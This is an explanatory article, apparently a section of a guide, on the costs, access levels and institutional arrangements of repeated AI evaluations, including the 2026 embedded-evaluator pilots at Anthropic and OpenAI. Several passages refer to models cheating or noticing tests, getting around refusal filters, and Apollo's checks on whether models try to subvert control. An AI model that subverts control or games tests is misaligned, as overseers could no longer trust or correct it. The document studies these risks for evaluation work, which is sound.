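| A person reads a quarter of the answers, at two minutes each | €200 | €800 |
| One day of preparation and analysis | €320 | €320 |
| Cost of one round | €550 | €1,240 |
| Cost of four rounds | €2,200 | €4,960 |
| Writing 600 more questions, at ten minutes each | – | €4,000 |

The agent's answers account for about 5% of the smaller budget, so a cheaper model would save the shop almost nothing. The last column shows the cost of halving the minimum detectable change, which takes four times as many questions. In the first year, the larger test costs €8,960, about four times as much as the smaller one. After that, the extra precision costs €2,760 a year.

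### Published prices

Tests of research ability are far more expensive. Epoch AI has a set of 68 open mathematics problems and allows up to $300 for each, so one attempt at the whole set costs up to $20,400. Quarterly tests of one system would cost up to $81,600 a year. One model's attempts have cost more than $220,000 in total, enough for almost 11 attempts at the whole set at the maximum price. Epoch also couldn't halve the minimum detectable change just by paying more, because it would need another 204 suitable problems.

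A dollar limit makes rounds harder to compare. If the provider halves its prices, $300 buys twice as many tokens, and the score may rise even though the model is the same. Fixed-setup runs therefore need a token limit. A dollar limit suits best-effort runs, which measure what a user can get for the money.

Most agent tests cost much less per attempt. Princeton-led researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covered nine models and nine tests, an average of about $1.84 per run. Long tasks can still be expensive when a tester needs many attempts. Detecting a doubled success rate in AISI's simulated network attack could take 4.2 billion tokens per round of testing, or $8,400 at an assumed average of $2 per million tokens.

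Timing people on the tasks for comparison can cost more than running the AI. For HCAST, a collection of 189 tasks, METR gathered 563 attempts by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the same work would cost over $150,000. Testers can spread this cost by reusing the times in later rounds, but if they replace a task, for example because it leaked, they have to pay people to attempt the new one.

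### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to save money is to run a smaller test in most months. Twelve full rounds a year would cost the shop €6,600. If the monthly test with 50 questions costs €60, eight of those and four full rounds would cost €2,680 a year. But the shop will miss some changes for up to three months, because they are small or none of the 50 questions covers them. Each false alarm also adds the price of a full round.

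Testers can also choose more informative questions. In the Rasch model, one answer gives p(1 − p) units of information about a system's ability, where p is the chance of a correct answer. A question with p = 50% gives 0.25, and one with p = 95% gives 0.0475, so 40 well-matched questions measure ability about as precisely as 210 easy ones. But the score on those 40 no longer estimates how often customers get a correct answer. The shop should also keep some easy questions, because without them it could miss a new fault in routine orders, which would affect the most customers.

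Stopping early, as in the sequential test by Richter and colleagues, saves the most questions when the change is large. If nothing has changed, the test usually runs to its full length and saves none. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the size of a change, because a test is more likely to stop when chance has made the difference look bigger. A shop that needs to know the size of the change, or which customers it affects, should ask the remaining questions after the test signals a change.

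Reusing stored outputs saves the cost of running the baseline again and can provide a baseline for something nobody measured at the time. If the shop starts counting how often the agent explains the complaints procedure, it can also count this in January's answers. But stored answers can't show how the old version would have handled a new question, and they still include the effects of any server fault in January.

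Better access can replace some spending. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that testers who can see token probabilities need fewer samples. If the answer is a single letter, one request shows the model's probability of choosing the right one, so the tester doesn't have to estimate it from many answers. In Miller's example, reading the probabilities would halve the minimum detectable change and save the tester from writing about 600 more questions. This doesn't work if the model reasons first, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning before it, which can vary from run to run.

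### What each kind of access reveals

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending requests and reading the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, or the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access gives a full view of the internal calculations and more control over fine-tuning. The table adds usage logs, which record what people and agents do with the system, and lists what each kind of access contributes to a repeated test.

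| Access | Change that an outsider can detect | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Different answers to ordinary users | Whether the model or a filter changed |
| Version without safeguards | A rise in dangerous capability behind the refusals and filters | Whether the public can reach that capability |
| Raw reasoning | More cheating, or more remarks about being tested | Anything the model does not write down |
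| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | Very small shifts, and abilities that brief training brings out | The internal cause |
| Weights and internal activations | A change in internal signals, such as those linked to recognising a test | How people use the system |
| Usage logs | New uses, and the frequency of known faults in real work | What the system could do if a skilled person tried harder |

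If a model's score on dangerous biology questions falls from 30% to 10% when tested through the public interface, the model may have become less capable, or a new filter may be blocking its answers. If the version without safeguards scores 32%, the filter is the likely explanation, and anyone who gets around it has a model about as dangerous as before.

Charnock and colleagues combine the depth of access with the amount of information that the developer provides, and propose three levels.

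| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | The standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | The developer's test methods, and error rates of its filters | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports and transcripts | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

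The EU's code of practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in detail. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match the three standards the code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes.

The suggested uses are partly circular for repeated tests, because a company that grants only AL1 for a minor update must already know that the update is minor, which the tests are meant to determine. An occasional AL2 round after supposedly minor updates would check that judgement.

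Developers have good reasons to limit access, since token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a list of successful ways around a filter would help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, accounts that expire, and supervised work on site. Cryptography may also help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind trial of tests in cryptographically secure environments. If such environments let testers use private questions without showing them to the provider, anchor items could stay secret for more than one round. Charnock and colleagues caution that existing tools of this kind are too inefficient and cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

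### What can go wrong before the second round

The baseline system may become unavailable, as some of the models tested by Facchini and METR did. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to superseded models important because it lets outsiders replicate results and makes it harder for developers to publish only the best runs. Testers should ask for a retirement date in writing and do any overlap round before that date.

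They can also download an open-weight model once and run it unchanged in every round as a control. If its score rises by 5 points between two rounds and noise can't explain the rise, the test has probably changed. The control costs little and nobody can withdraw it, but it can't replace the retired version, because a new harness may help one model more than another.

Model names cause fewer problems if the contract specifies a snapshot instead of an alias. Terms of use may be harder to deal with, because a best-effort run often includes attempts to get around refusals, and a provider might treat these as misuse and close the account. Testers therefore need written permission that covers all planned rounds.

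One-off contracts leave the next round open to negotiation. Some existing contracts can also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A company that could approve publication of one round and block the next might keep the worst results out of the public series. A contract for several rounds should therefore name a few figures that the evaluator will publish every time, whatever the results.

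Short test windows limit what evaluators can find in a round of testing. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the EU code's 20 business days and perhaps too little to measure a time horizon fully. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses. But with a longer window, the developer may change the model before release, so the results would apply to a different version from the one released.

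Differences in testing time or level of access between rounds can also create a false trend. If testers have one week in the first round and four in the second, they will probably find more in the second, even if the model hasn't changed. They can reserve the first week of each round for the same set of tests and report those results separately.

### Who should run the tests

Developers have the most access and can test before every change, faster than any outsider could, but they also have a stake in the results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives reasons for involving others, including checking safety claims and finding blind spots.

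Paid contractors can supply staff quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside tester that works inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in testing capacity over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the companies already run a joint business group.

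That arrangement conflicts with a condition in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The signatories ask that evaluators have no other significant business with the company they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so the conflict won't necessarily determine its conclusions. But a contractor that wants to run the next round has a reason not to displease its client. A multi-year contract signed before the first result would weaken that incentive.

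Nonprofit evaluators can refuse developers' money. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But an evaluator with its own money still needs the developer to grant access, and it may lose that access after an unwelcome report. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for protection against retaliation as well as secure funding.

Public institutes don't depend on developers for their income and can treat several companies alike. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that tests with the US and UK government institutes led to concrete improvements to the company's systems. The institutes still rely on voluntary cooperation for much of their access, and a government may have its own reasons to favour a national company.

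Independent researchers can usually test a system only through its public interface, but they choose their own questions and can publish without anyone's approval. They found several of the unannounced changes described earlier. The letter's signatories want embedded evaluation to complement this work, and they also call for broader access for independent researchers.

Small customers can share the cost. If 20 shops that use the same model split the bill for the 800-question test, each would pay €248 a year after the first year. Each shop would still have to test its own instructions and refund limit.

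### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary and much less specific than the earlier promises.

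The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control by the company. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that it reserved approval rights only for evaluators it hadn't worked with before. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

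Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. METR's staff have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators start at lower levels of access, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

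A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The assessors' terms differ considerably, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show. The table also includes Anthropic's arrangements with METR and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks.

| Evaluator and company | Task | Important limit |
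|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | The first phase covers that run only |
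| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to subvert control | Evidence from talks with staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, from December | No publication of results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

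Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

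OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the planned investigations but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support both judgements, because outsiders will see material they couldn't reach before, but OpenAI decides much of what they see and whom they may question.

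### Whether access produces evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection that would remain even if every company fully kept its promise. An evaluator can work in a developer's office for months and still not know which observations would justify calling a model safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

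The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it can be to turn access into findings. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers had six days on site, in three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More time would have helped, but so would a tested method for checking the agents' work. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.)

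Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers one reply, which is to have developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to confirm or refute them. In its OpenAI pilot, Apollo will examine four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning that leads to it would be detectable.

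This gives the evaluators a definite target, but some claims are easier to test than others. Evaluators could refute the third with one clear case, but they can't prove it from any finite sample. If they read 3,000 random transcripts and find no attempt, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. Among ten million transcripts, that could still mean almost 10,000 attempts. If the readers recognise only half of all attempts, the limit doubles. A useful report would state this limit and the share of planted examples that the readers found.

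Another response is to standardise the reports. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods, the resources used and the checks on the results. Its separate guidance says a report should also state which claim the test was designed to examine. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' work. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot, and will also list which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. Readers can then tell whether Transluce investigated a question and found no fault, or couldn't investigate it.

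METR had access to non-public evidence in its earlier reviews of Anthropic. For a 2025 pilot, this included internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence the reviewers had, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark every conclusion that relies on non-public evidence, so that outsiders can see how much of the argument depends on evidence they can't check.

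Supporters of embedding can also reply that standards develop through use, and that some evidence, such as training records, exists only inside the companies. These are good reasons to begin before the standards are complete, as long as evaluators don't overstate their early findings. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader access. If they find more faults than in the first assessment, the broader access may be the reason, so Transluce should repeat part of its December work under the original conditions.
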